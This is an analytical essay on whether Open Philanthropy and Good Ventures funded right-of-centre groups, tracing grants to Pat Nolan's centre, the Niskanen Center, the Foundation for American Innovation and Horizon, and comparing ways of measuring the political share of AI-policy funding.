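The centre's head, Pat Nolan, had once led the Republicans in the California Assembly and championed prison building. In 1992 prosecutors charged him after an FBI sting in which agents lobbied for a fictional shrimp-processing company, and he served 25 months in federal prison. According to *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (Dagan and Teles, 2015), Nolan grew close during his sentence to Charles Colson, a former aide to President Nixon who had founded an evangelical ministry for inmates after his own time in prison. After his release, Nolan ran the ministry's policy work and spent years recruiting well-known conservatives to the cause.

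Chloe Cockburn, who led Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme, approached Nolan in autumn 2015 and asked for a proposal. Open Philanthropy's *American Conservative Union Foundation — Center for Criminal Justice Reform (2016)* explains that the staff wanted to build new political constituencies for reform as well as strengthen existing ones. They thought Nolan could raise Republican support but was missing opportunities because he had no personal staff. Most of the $200,000 was for one employee, at $120,000 in salary and $30,000 in benefits, who would stand in for Nolan with Congress and state officials, write up his ideas and keep in touch with people who attended CPAC. The other $50,000 was for social media contractors.

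The staff worried that the centre might spend too much time on changes that conservatives liked but that would keep few people out of prison, such as *mens rea* reform, which concerns how far prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind. They also disagreed with some of the Union's positions on other subjects, though Nolan had told them that he ran his centre largely independently of it. They expected to have trouble telling what difference an assistant had made.

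Open Philanthropy's staff planned a formal check after six months, another after a year to look for an effect on federal sentencing reform, and a fuller evaluation near the end of the grant. They would ask which issues the centre had worked on, how far its contact list and readership had grown, and how many articles, meetings and letters signed by conservatives it had produced. Most of these questions concern activity, which is easier to count than influence on a law. The brief notices of the later grants report no answers, although four renewals suggest that the staff were satisfied. Open Philanthropy described the 2017 grant as enough to maintain the centre's staffing level.

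The worry about *mens rea* reform partly supports the Bull Moose Project's complaint that the network hires conservatives to promote an agenda set by others. Open Philanthropy wanted fewer people in prison and valued conservative work to the extent it served that goal. But Nolan had come to share that goal through his faith and his own imprisonment long before Cockburn called him, so the grant was not the reason he held that view.

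### Under 1% of the programme

Fox News reported in 2026 that Open Philanthropy had given $130 million for criminal justice reform, mostly to progressive groups. The Union's $993,000 is less than 0.8% of that. The largest recipient, the Alliance for Safety and Justice, got $11.75 million in three grants, nearly twelve times as much as the Union. It wants to replace imprisonment with community safety programmes and help for trauma victims. JustLeadershipUSA got $4.44 million and Color of Change about $3.26 million, and Fox quoted people at both calling for less policing or less police funding. Curtis Schube of the Center to Advance Security in America told Fox that the funder "quietly funds all kinds of radical projects". "Quietly" is unfair, because Open Philanthropy listed its grants in a public database.

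Fox acknowledged that some of the money had gone to conservative groups but put the Union's total at $612,000. No combination of the five grants adds up to that figure. The first three total $618,000, so Fox may have stopped counting at 2018 and made a small error.

The size of the whole programme is also uncertain. The $130 million matches the figure for six years of grants in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* (Robinson and Berger, 2021). *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Sempere, 2022) counts $199.6 million from 2013 to 2021, a longer period, and may include the $50 million Open Philanthropy gave to launch the programme's successor. Inside Philanthropy's *With More Donors on Board, Open Philanthropy Is Spinning Its Criminal Justice* puts the total at more than $250 million, but that includes money the team advised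 on as well as money it gave. The Union's share falls to 0.5% using Sempere's total and 0.4% using Inside Philanthropy's.

Counting other grantees would raise the right-of-centre share of the $130 million. Just Liberty, a Texas group, received $530,000 in its first grant. According to the funder's description, reproduced on the online reference site Longterm Wiki, the group's constituency included centre-right voters whom Republican lawmakers were likely to heed. Including that grant would bring the share to about 1.2%, though having some centre-right supporters does not make a group conservative. Even if the true conservative total were five times what the Union received, it would be under 4% of the $130 million.

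Other funders also paid conservatives to make this case, and some paid more than Open Philanthropy. The MacArthur Foundation's grant list *R Street Institute* shows $2.295 million in criminal justice grants between 2016 and 2022 to R Street, a centre-right think tank that argued to conservative audiences for jailing fewer people. That total is more than twice what the Union received.

By the portfolio test, the programme leaned heavily to the left. But the dollar totals may understate its attention to the right, because some kinds of work cost more than others. Hiring one assistant for a man who already knows the leading conservatives costs little, while a national organisation that mobilises crime victims or former prisoners needs millions. Cockburn also preferred groups led by former prisoners and their families. Nolan met that description, but few conservative think tanks would.

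The choice of cause may have reflected the donors' politics. Sempere estimated that a year of healthy life cost about $8,160 through broad prison reform and $245 through malaria nets, and wondered why a funder devoted to cost-effectiveness had entered the field. One of Sempere's eight hypotheses, all marked as speculation, was that Moskovitz and Tuna's progressive beliefs had influenced them. In an early write-up, also reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the funder gave a different reason: conservatives and progressives had recently converged on reform, and more than twenty states had passed reform packages, so the issue offered unusually good prospects. The two explanations could both be true, since a progressive donor who wants results has good reason to choose a progressive cause that Republicans have begun to support.

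In November 2021 Open Philanthropy turned the programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, under Cockburn. Robinson and Berger wrote in a post that the best global health charities did more good per dollar than work for people in rich countries. Just Impact's $50 million in starting money was meant to last three and a half years, and Inside Philanthropy reported another $39 million from five other donors. The decision ended Open Philanthropy's own programme for groups of all political leanings, so the end of the Union's grants in 2021 does not show that it turned against conservatives. Robinson later answered "This is false" when Habryka's claim reached the Effective Altruism Forum. As a co-author of the post, he must have known the programme well, and the Union would have been a much better example than a Norwegian think tank.

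### Credit for the First Step Act

Coefficient Giving's spokesperson told Fox that the old programme had aimed to make the public safer, cut government spending and help families stay together. The spokesperson gave one example, the Union's centre under Nolan, which had received less than 1% of the programme's money. The spokesperson also mentioned the First Step Act, a federal law that Doug Collins, a Republican, first introduced and Donald Trump signed in December 2018. It eased some mandatory minimum sentences, applied an earlier cut in crack cocaine penalties to people already in prison and expanded rehabilitation.

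The spokesperson said only that Congress had passed the law "while Open Philanthropy was funding this work". That is accurate, but most readers will infer that the grants helped, which is harder to establish.

The Union clearly took part. A Townhall article (2018) by a former Union intern reported that the Union and Families Against Mandatory Minimums, a sentencing-reform group, had organised a letter against two senators' amendments, which the signatories called "poison pills". Eren's *Reform Nation*, a history of the law, treats cooperation between right-wing groups like the Union and left-wing groups like the American Civil Liberties Union as a major part of the law's success. The left-wing groups changed the final text by withholding their support until the bill included sentencing reform.

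But the Union was one of many backers of the bill. Smith (2024), a former Trump administration official who worked on the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that its right-of-centre backers included the Union, Right on Crime, Americans for Prosperity and Prison Fellowship, and also credited police organisations. Eren describes lobbying by the Texas donor Doug Deason, Koch Industries and Kim Kardashian. Senator Dick Durbin, in the Congressional Record, attributed the bill's passage to years of negotiation between senators of both parties. In an interview for *Historic Bipartisan Justice Reform Turns Five*, published by Arnold Ventures, a funder of such reforms, Eren also stressed that crime in 2018 was half its 1992 level, so voters were unlikely to punish a politician for supporting the bill.

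Most of the change among conservatives had happened before Open Philanthropy's first grant. Colson founded his ministry in 1976. Texas, under Republican control, chose treatment and probation over new prisons in 2007, and in 2010 a Texas think tank launched Right on Crime with famous signatories whom Nolan had recruited. Dagan and Teles published this history in September 2015, eight months before the grant. They begin their explanation with conditions that no donor controlled: crime had fallen, Democrats had neutralised it as an issue, Republicans who now ran whole states had to pay for the prisons, and the party was growing more hostile to government in general. *Prison break*, their later book, argues that tight budgets after the recession explain only a small part of the change.

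Those conditions made a change possible, and trusted conservatives then brought it about. Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016) explains the change through what the Yale professor Dan Kahan calls "identity vouching", in which a respected member of a political camp assures the others that a new position is compatible with who they are. Newt Gingrich, who had promoted harsh sentences as a congressman, told Dagan and Teles that Colson and Nolan were "absolutely central" to his own change of mind. Such interviews may overstate the reformers' influence, since reformers had reason to remember their own efforts as decisive, but Gingrich was crediting others.

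Outside money did matter to this effort. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a centrist foundation, paid for Nolan's advocacy, and the liberal Public Welfare Foundation supported the policy arm of Colson's ministry. Other foundations had therefore funded such work before Open Philanthropy did, and Nolan might have found another donor without its grants. Open Philanthropy also funded the liberal side of the coalition. Good Ventures' *Dream Corps — Criminal Justice and Criminalization* records $500,000 in December 2016 for the team of Van Jones, a liberal activist who had hosted a conference on reform with Gingrich. Any credit Open Philanthropy deserves for the law should be based on grants like that one as well as the Union's.

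The grants could have been worthwhile even if their influence was slight. Sempere quotes a rule that the programme's staff applied where they could, which valued a year of prison averted at $50,000 and sought a return of at least 100 times the grant. Every $500 therefore had to avert one year. The $618,000 that the Union's foundation had received by the end of 2018 would need to avert 1,236 years, before any discount for uncertainty. Families Against Mandatory Minimums estimated that 30,000 people had left federal prison under the law in its first five years. If they left a year early on average, the grants would meet the standard if they were responsible for about 4% of the effect. That is a plausible share for an organisation in the middle of the coalition, but the law had so many backers that nobody could identify a 4% contribution from its history.

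### The Niskanen Center

Open Philanthropy's other large right-of-centre grantee outside AI was the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy lists grants of $360,000 in 2015, $400,000 in 2018 and $200,000 in 2020 for Niskanen's work on immigration, a total of $960,000. As with Nolan, Open Philanthropy made the first approach. It wanted rich countries to admit more people, including workers without advanced skills, and had found very few groups that agreed.

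In its account of the 2015 grant, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that Niskanen wanted more immigration to increase human liberty, while the funder wanted it to increase human welfare. The staff saw two ways the grant could do harm. It might free up Niskanen's general funds for libertarian projects that the staff would oppose, and paying a libertarian group "could conceivably compromise our reputation" among people with other politics. They thought neither was likely and recommended the grant.

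Whether Niskanen counts as right-of-centre depends on the year and on whether it is judged by its label, its people or its policies. In 2015 its label and people clearly qualified. Open Philanthropy called it libertarian, and most of its donors described themselves that way. Its founder, Jerry Taylor, had spent many years at the libertarian Cato Institute, and its immigration analyst had worked for a Republican congressman. But it wanted a carbon tax, lower military spending and more immigration, a programme few Republicans would have recognised as their own once Trump led the party. Late in 2018 Taylor announced in an essay, *The Alternative to Ideology*, that he had given up libertarianism. Good Ventures' *Niskanen Center — Research on Immigration Policy (2020)*, which covers an exit grant, still described the centre as libertarian.

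Someone who stops counting Niskanen as right-of-centre after Taylor's essay would therefore exclude only the last $200,000, though judging the group by its policies might mean excluding all the funding. Other donors did see the group as a way to reach the right. The Carnegie Corporation, for example, supported work by Linda Chavez, a former Reagan official and a senior fellow at Niskanen, to engage conservatives on immigration reform.

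### How far the precedent reaches

Together the two groups received just under $2 million, so some of Good Ventures' money did go to the American right. The search of the full grant record that Habryka cited, which found no conservative policy groups, missed an obvious one. However, all these grants predate the change that Habryka describes in Moskovitz.

These grants are a limited precedent because the funder already shared the grantees' goals. Nolan wanted fewer people in prison, and Niskanen wanted more immigrants. Dagan and Teles call this kind of agreement "transpartisan", meaning that each side reaches the same policy from its own principles, without compromising. A funder can support such allies without giving up any of its beliefs. The equivalent in AI policy would be a conservative who wants safeguards on powerful models for conservative reasons. Funding a free-market institute that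 opposes most AI rules would be a much harder test of the funder's tolerance, and neither grantee resembles such an institute.

Dagan and Teles doubted that reformers could often repeat the success. They thought the same approach would work best on issues that conservatives could see as limits on the state, such as surveillance or military spending, and was unlikely to work where the remedy was more regulation, as with climate change. Prison reform also had no powerful opponent inside the Republican coalition. Compulsory testing of AI models is regulation, and parts of the technology industry that now give heavily to Republicans oppose it. However, Dagan and Teles were writing before Trump's first election, when hostility to government united the party more than it does now, and they did not foresee conservatives like Steve Bannon demanding that the federal government inspect a private company's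 products.

Their advice to donors depends less on the issue. The outside foundations that succeeded chose people with deep roots in the conservative movement, let them make the argument in their own terms, and did not publicize the foundations' role. Nolan's record and his time in prison also protected him from suspicion that liberals had bought his views. Open Philanthropy followed most of this advice with Nolan, including by paying for an assistant and leaving the message to him.

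## What the AI-policy grant record shows

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre technology think tank in Washington, is the closest parallel in AI policy to Pat Nolan's centre. Open Philanthropy recommended grants to it of $552,500 in June 2023 and $423,500 in July 2024, a total of $976,000, and called the second an exit grant. Habryka would not name the right-leaning groups he thought had lost out, so FAI is the best-documented case for testing his claim.

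### A conservative grantee gained and dropped

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and took its present name in 2023, the year of the first grant. Its published donor list is unusually mixed. It includes the Bradley and Scaife foundations, which have supported conservative causes for decades, but also Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

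Open Philanthropy described its 2023 grant to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) as support for "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety", and Good Ventures has the same notice on its site. The notice includes no budget, so the best guide to what the money bought is FAI's work at the time. In late 2023, according to FAI's *Quarterly Activities Update Q4 2023* (2023), its podcast interviewed the investor Marc Andreessen about his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and its senior economist, Samuel Hammond, wrote a critique. FAI lets its staff disagree in public and generally takes no positions as an institution. A funder could therefore pay for Hammond's work on AI risk while FAI also gave airtime to one of the best-known opponents of AI regulation.

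The dates fit the critics' account. Habryka says Moskovitz's attitude changed in mid-2023 or early 2024. Good Ventures announced its withdrawals in June 2024, and the exit grant came a month later. That autumn, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The 2023 grant had paid for advocacy as well as research.

But Good Ventures was also leaving work unrelated to American conservatives. Open Philanthropy recorded a $582,000 exit grant to FABRIC, a Czech charity that runs summer camps on reasoning, and another of $69,900 to a group that campaigns against crates for pregnant pigs. In its notice of FAI's exit grant, Open Philanthropy gave no reason for leaving and mentioned only "operational support". Its staff may have been disappointed with FAI's results. They may also have doubted that FAI reduced AI risk at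 all, as did the forum commenter who thought conservative AI think tanks were speeding up the race.

Later publications from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) would give such a doubter mixed evidence. According to its *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026), FAI's researchers urged the government to open up its data to speed American AI development. They also found gaps in the security standards for AI data centres and proposed ways to monitor AI agents and intervene when something goes wrong. Someone who wanted slower progress would dislike the first paper and welcome the other two.

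The timing alone would be weak evidence of a political motive, since Good Ventures dropped many unrelated groups in the same period. Muehlhauser's admission makes the case considerably stronger. Political limits probably played some part in the decision about FAI, but one grantee is not enough evidence to determine how far the withdrawal extended.

### Todd's list

In December 2024, Todd (2024) wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* that Good Ventures had "recently stopped funding" several categories of work. He listed "many Republican-leaning think tanks" first, with FAI as the example. The other categories were the rationality community, outreach to high-school students, and "post-alignment" causes such as the possible sentience of digital minds.

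This list is Todd's own account. He co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and he wrote the list for his Substack newsletter and shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 December. 80,000 Hours republished it in January 2025 with a note that he had written it in a personal capacity.

Todd was well informed, as one of twelve people who advised Jaan Tallinn on grants in the second half of 2024 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). The fund runs grant rounds in which a panel reviews applications and recommends amounts to a donor. Todd guessed that groups in the areas that Good Ventures had left, or did not fully fund, had access to only about a quarter of philanthropic AI safety money. He estimated that in the round he had just worked on, these groups had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. At double the usual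 bar, a conservative institute would need to promise twice as much risk reduction per dollar as a university centre to win the same grant.

Todd warned that the categories were his own, not the funder's, and he named only one Republican-leaning think tank. If Good Ventures had stopped funding "many", it must once have funded many, but its public AI grants give little sign of that. Either some of those grants were never published or Todd was generalising from a few cases. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that the post had persuaded him to sell $200,000 more of his OpenAI shares than he otherwise would have, so that he could donate quickly.

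### FAI after the exit grant

FAI grew after Good Ventures left. Its president, Zach Graves, reported that staff and revenue rose significantly in 2025. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* records a 2025 grant of $1.7 million over two years for a project on reforming the federal government. That was more than both Open Philanthropy grants combined. The Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* lists general support tied to its programme on modernising Congress. Neither grant was for AI. Tallinn was the more relevant donor for AI work, giving $777,000 in general support in 2025.

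Todd had recommended giving Hammond money for a new fellowship, which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) opened in June 2025, according to its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship Reception*. About 20 conservative policy professionals at a time take part for eight weeks alongside their jobs. They attend a weekly lunch or dinner session, write a short policy memo and go on a weekend retreat. FAI has since renamed the programme. Its *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* describes the version planned for winter 2027, which offers a $1,500 stipend and covers national security, energy, competition with China, jobs, and the effects of AI on children and families. The speakers include Palantir's chief technology officer, a senior official of Trump's National Security Council and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress.

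The fellowship is close to what both Akash and Muehlhauser had asked for. It takes people who already understand Republican ideas and teaches them about AI. But it started only after Muehlhauser's main donor had left. FAI could continue without that donor because it could turn to conservative foundations, liberal foundations and technology companies. A new group with the same idea but no other backers might never have started such a fellowship.

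The fellowship may do less for AI safety than its admirers hope. Its listed subjects don't include catastrophic risk, though it could come up under several of them. Hammond's team does work on catastrophic risk elsewhere. The team mentors trainees at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists the projects, which include outside audits of AI companies, preparations for AI-assisted cyberattacks and finding jobs for centre-right AI specialists.

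In 2026 Moskovitz himself appeared among FAI's donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists "Jaan Tallinn & Dustin Moskovitz" as the source of two sums for FAI, $254,000 and $785,000. The sums follow the order of the names, so Moskovitz evidently gave the $785,000, more than either grant Open Philanthropy had recommended. It was for general support, so FAI may spend it on any of its work.

Moskovitz's part of that round was about $29 million across some 70 grants, of which FAI's was the tenth largest. The largest, just over $3 million, went to Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, and $94,000 went to Non-Trivial, a programme for high-school students. Todd had named FAI, Lightcone and Non-Trivial as groups that Good Ventures no longer funded, so within two years Moskovitz was supporting groups from three of the four abandoned categories.

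The gift shows that Moskovitz is now willing to have his name appear beside a conservative AI group's, but not that he was equally willing in 2024. He also gave it through a different adviser, which had already been supporting FAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named only Tallinn as the funder when it invited applications, so Moskovitz seems to have joined later and backed a wide range of the projects the panel favored. That would be a notable change for a donor who had wanted more control over his grants, and it may reflect his attitude to advisers more than his attitude to conservatives.

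He did not join Tallinn in giving $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative group that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. This is weak evidence of a political motive, because Tallinn was also the only donor in that round to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and to the Centre for the Governance of AI, neither of which is conservative.

The gift is consistent with the October 2025 update, in which Good Ventures became open to more right-of-centre work, but it didn't come from Coefficient's own grantmaking. FAI's donor list uses the name Coefficient, which the organisation adopted that November, but the list includes past supporters, so the entry may refer only to the grants of 2023 and 2024.

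### The larger grants

Most of the money for US AI policy went to groups with no party label. The largest sums include the $11.8 million that Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that studies AI standards and the control of computing power, was almost as large. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces the funder's notice of that grant.

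| Grantee | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11,800,000 (2023) | Fellowships in government and think tanks |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11,510,081 over two years (2025) | General support |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 over two years | General support |
| RAND Corporation | $2,500,000 | Policy training and a research fund |
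| SeedAI | $1,610,178 (2025) | General support |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $976,000 (2023 and 2024) | AI safety policy work, then an exit grant |

These six entries total $31.4 million. They leave out some earlier support, including an April 2024 grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and $2.9 million that helped start Horizon.

Open Philanthropy let Jason Matheny, RAND's president, decide how to spend its gift. It said that Muehlhauser had recommended the gift and that Matheny's earlier work had impressed the staff. The Examiner reports that others have described Matheny as a "luminary" of effective altruism. He had founded the Georgetown research centre where Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes used to work. Staff who give this much freedom to people they know and trust will tend to favour their own circle, and few conservatives belonged to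 this one. That could produce a left-leaning list of grantees even if the staff never rejected anyone for being a Republican.

Conservatives can also point to the effect of such grants. The Examiner quotes Matheny telling colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action on AI. Joe Biden was president then, so the work helped a Democratic administration, but there was no Republican administration for RAND to advise that year.

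### Sorting the same grants by different tests

The right-of-centre share of these six entries is 3.1% if groups are judged by how they label their programmes as well as themselves, and zero if only their descriptions of themselves count. None of the six calls itself conservative, libertarian or Republican. FAI describes itself in terms of technology, talent and "the American republic", without naming a political camp. But it named its fellowship "Conservative" and recruits only conservatives to it, so a test that, like the second, leaves FAI out is plainly too strict.

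The right-of-centre share is higher if groups are classified by the careers of the people who run them. Graves worked at the R Street Institute and the libertarian Cato Institute before FAI. SeedAI calls itself nonpartisan, but its founder, Austin Carson, was legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas. Including SeedAI raises the share to 8.2%. By the same test, the Center for Responsible Innovation is left-of-centre, because its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. RAND could also count as left-of-centre, since Matheny worked in Biden's White House. The Center and RAND together received 17.5% of the money, about twice the right-of-centre share. The remaining 74% went to Horizon and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose founders came from research rather than party politics.

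The right's share is much larger if grants are classified by whom a group reaches. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. If 60% of Horizon's grant is therefore attributed to the right, along with all of FAI's, the total is $8.1 million. Counting all of Horizon's grant, because the programme reaches Republicans, raises the total to $12.8 million.

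| Test | What counts as right-of-centre | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's own label | Nothing | $0 | 0% |
| Label on its programmes | FAI | $976,000 | 3.1% |
| Leader's career | FAI and SeedAI | $2,586,178 | 8.2% |
| Audience, in proportion | FAI and 60% of Horizon | $8,056,000 | 25.7% |
| Audience, all or nothing | FAI and Horizon | $12,776,000 | 40.7% |

The critics and the funder's staff can both cite these grants accurately. Habryka and Akash were asking whether conservatives run any of the funded groups, and the relevant figure is between 3% and 8%. Muehlhauser was describing work that involves policymakers from both parties. The two highest figures probably understate that work, since the other four groups must also brief some Republicans. The last two rows measure bipartisan outreach, which doesn't make an organisation conservative, so they don't address the complaint about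 who gets the money.

There are so few grants that a single one can change the result. Adding Moskovitz's 2026 donations to FAI ($785,000) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy ($465,000) would raise the share from 3.1% to 5.4% on the test that counts only FAI.

### Asking a language model

When Habryka defended his claim on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2024, he gave OpenAI's o1-preview model a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024 and asked whether any went to a right-of-centre think tank or organisation in the United States. The model found none. The spreadsheet did not go back far enough to include the grants to the American Conservative Union or the Niskanen Center, so the model could not have found them.

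Open Philanthropy now lists FAI's exit grant in its public database among the grants of 2024, so a complete spreadsheet would have contained it. But Open Philanthropy often published grants months after recommending them, so the spreadsheet may have been incomplete. In a later answer, the model picked out eleven grants with their dates, all between January and June. If the data had covered ten months evenly, the chance of that would be less than 1%. The July grant to FAI was therefore probably missing. If it was there, the model failed to recognise the group, whose name doesn't indicate its politics.

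The omission did not weaken Habryka's argument. An exit grant to a right-of-centre group is still a grant, but it marks the end of the funding, which was his point. He did acknowledge that the data would contain few counterexamples even if he was wrong, because Good Ventures had changed its approach less than a year earlier.

Another forum user suspected that the model was failing to identify any of the grants as political, and suggested asking the same question about the left. When Habryka did so, the model classed eleven of the 151 grants as left of centre. They were worth $6.4 million, or about 4% of the money. Eight of the eleven concerned other countries or international work, including a study tour in Ghana and economic reform in India, although Habryka's original question was about American organisations. Two of the remaining three went to groups that want more housing built, a cause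 that the other user thought neither left nor right. The last was $2.5 million for a trade association of companies that make plant-based food.

So the model had applied a looser standard to the left than to the right. None of the eleven grants concerned AI, and Habryka said he would have liked it to look harder at the AI grants, some of which he thought leaned left. The exercise is decent evidence that few American conservative groups received published grants in the first half of 2024, but it provides almost no information about the political balance of the AI-policy grants, which he and his critics were arguing about.

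### Horizon's fellows in Congress

Horizon's record is relevant to two charges against Good Ventures' grantees, that they avoid Republicans and that they infiltrate Republican offices. A 1970 law allows nonprofits like Horizon to pay the salaries of fellows who work in government. Besides the fifteen congressional placements, Horizon has sent fellows to the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. The Heritage Foundation, one of the most influential conservative think tanks, has also taken Horizon fellows.

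The placement of fellows in nine Republican offices and six Democratic ones is strong evidence against the idea that Good Ventures' money keeps its grantees away from the right. It is not evidence of a tilt towards Republicans, because placing each fellow by coin toss would put nine or more of the fifteen in Republican offices about 30% of the time. The count also does not show the fellows' own politics, which is what Akash would want to know, since a Democrat can work for a Republican senator on computer chips.

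The Washington Examiner's investigation centred on whether the fellows advance their funders' policies. Many effective altruists want to limit exports of advanced chips to China. According to Horizon's profiles, two fellows worked on such controls, one for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. A third worked for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. During that fellow's placement, Banks's office and that of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote letters together about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill.

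Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill. Even if the fellow helped, Republicans who want a hard line on China had their own reasons to support export controls. The investigation found no office that changed its position after a fellow arrived, which would have been more damaging.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest in which the AI industry was placing staff in Congress. His objection to outsiders paying people who may draft laws is serious and would apply whatever the fellows believed. But "the AI industry" poorly describes Horizon's main backers, and the export controls that worried the Examiner would hurt Nvidia's sales. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves the fellows' work to their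 hosts. A source close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and the Examiner found that some had published essays against heavy AI regulation.

The offices that hosted fellows later hire many of them permanently. The Examiner sees this as how Horizon's influence lasts. The hiring also suggests that the offices, including Republican ones, were satisfied with the fellows, since they could easily have let them go.

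Habryka predicted that Horizon would risk its Open Philanthropy funding if the public came to associate it with the right. Horizon has since acted as though it doesn't share that fear. In early 2026 it started a training network for almost 40 AI-policy professionals with FAI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank with ties to both parties. Working with FAI, which Good Ventures had dropped eighteen months earlier, would have been reckless if the funder punished such associations. This evidence is imperfect because the network is bipartisan and the donors had already signalled in the October 2025 update that they were becoming more relaxed.

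### What the public record leaves out

When a donor other than Good Ventures funds a conservative group on Coefficient's advice, neither the donor nor the group has to announce it. Money can also pass through intermediaries. According to the Examiner, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds charitable accounts for wealthy people in technology, has sent millions more to Horizon. FAI lists the same foundation among its supporters, along with DonorsTrust, which holds similar accounts for conservative donors. FAI also thanks individual donors who wish to stay anonymous.

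If other donors had given an undisclosed $3 million to conservative AI groups on Open Philanthropy's advice, adding it to the six entries would raise the right-of-centre share from 3.1% to 11.6%. That amount is plausible, given the sums that Muehlhauser said were available. Unpublished grants to progressive groups would lower the share.

If the missing grants were several million dollars that Open Philanthropy steered from other donors to conservative groups, then its staff were doing what Muehlhauser said they were doing, and the published record makes them look more partisan than they were. But such grants would also strengthen the case that Good Ventures avoided conservative groups, because other donors had to fund them.

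Even a complete list of grants would do less to settle the argument than a list of rejected applicants, with the reasons.

### Caleb Watney's appointment

Caleb Watney took over US AI policy at Coefficient Giving in July 2026. He also oversees government relations and the Abundance and Growth Fund, which supports work on housing, energy, infrastructure and science. Coefficient said he was building a new team of grantmakers and "policy entrepreneurs".

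Putting AI and abundance under one person could help groups like FAI. Much of FAI's work concerns permits for power plants, the electricity grid and the funding of science, all of which fit the abundance fund better than an AI safety budget. Watney can consider all of such a group's work, whereas Muehlhauser's team would have looked mainly at its effect on AI risk. He also has a link to FAI through Fist, who speaks at its fellowship and works at the institute Watney co-founded. People who worry about a race to build powerful AI may be less pleased that the same official is responsible for both AI policy and speeding up technological progress.

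The rest of the team will affect who feels able to apply for grants. Zachary Atran, a senior adviser on US AI policy, joined Coefficient Giving in March 2026, before Watney, according to the organization's profile of him. He came from the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and had worked on a House Democratic commission on AI and a bipartisan House task force.

The most visible changes so far are organisational. Muehlhauser's team is now called AI Governance and International Policy. It may still recommend some US grants, though Coefficient hopes that Watney will eventually take charge of all of them.

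## Was money short, or were people and proposals?

Muehlhauser said that money for conservative AI-policy work was easier to find than good proposals. If he was wrong and money was the limit, there should be conservative groups with sound plans that Open Philanthropy turned away, others that shrank or closed for lack of money, and applicants waiting for any new donor. If he was right, donors would have money that nobody could use, few groups would apply, and the same small set of names would appear on every funder's list.

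Open Philanthropy's record gives little evidence of whether the shortage was of money or of people and proposals. Nobody in the 2024 arguments named a conservative AI group that Open Philanthropy had rejected, and the Foundation for American Innovation grew after losing Good Ventures' support. Muehlhauser did not say how many conservative groups had applied or how much of the available money had gone unspent.

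A count of applications would also be hard to interpret, because it would miss people who were discouraged from applying. Suppose ten Republican congressional aides consider leaving their jobs to start AI institutes, but eight give up because they have heard that the main funder avoids conservatives. The other two apply, and one has a good plan. The funder's staff see two applications and one fundable group, and conclude in good faith that proposals are scarce. A better test is to see what happens when a funder seeks out such people or tells them plainly that they are welcome.

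### How much of the money was Good Ventures'

Groups that Good Ventures would not fund had to rely on other donors, so Habryka and Muehlhauser argued over how much of the giving influenced by Open Philanthropy came from Good Ventures. Habryka thought it was about 95%, and Muehlhauser said this was untrue. Habryka then offered to bet that the figure for 2024 would be above 90%, after adjusting for Open Philanthropy's real influence on each grant. He thought Open Philanthropy should get no credit for grants that donors would have made anyway. Muehlhauser did not take the bet.

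In March 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reported that funders other than Good Ventures had supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. That figure might have settled the matter, and by that measure Habryka would have lost.

But the phrase "raised or directed" probably covers all of the Lead Exposure Action Fund, a joint fund against lead poisoning that collected $104 million in 2024 to spend over four years. The fund is evidently the shared pool in Habryka's earlier calculation, which gave Open Philanthropy half the credit for other donors' money. He guessed that Good Ventures had supplied a fifth of the pool. Combining Berger's 15% with Habryka's estimate of $600 million a year from Good Ventures gives quite different answers depending on how one counts the lead fund.

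| Way of counting 2024 | From other donors | Good Ventures' share |
|---|---|---|
| All money raised or directed | $106 million | 85% |
| Only a quarter of the lead fund | $44 million | 93% |
| The same, with half credit to Open Philanthropy | $22 million | 96.5% |

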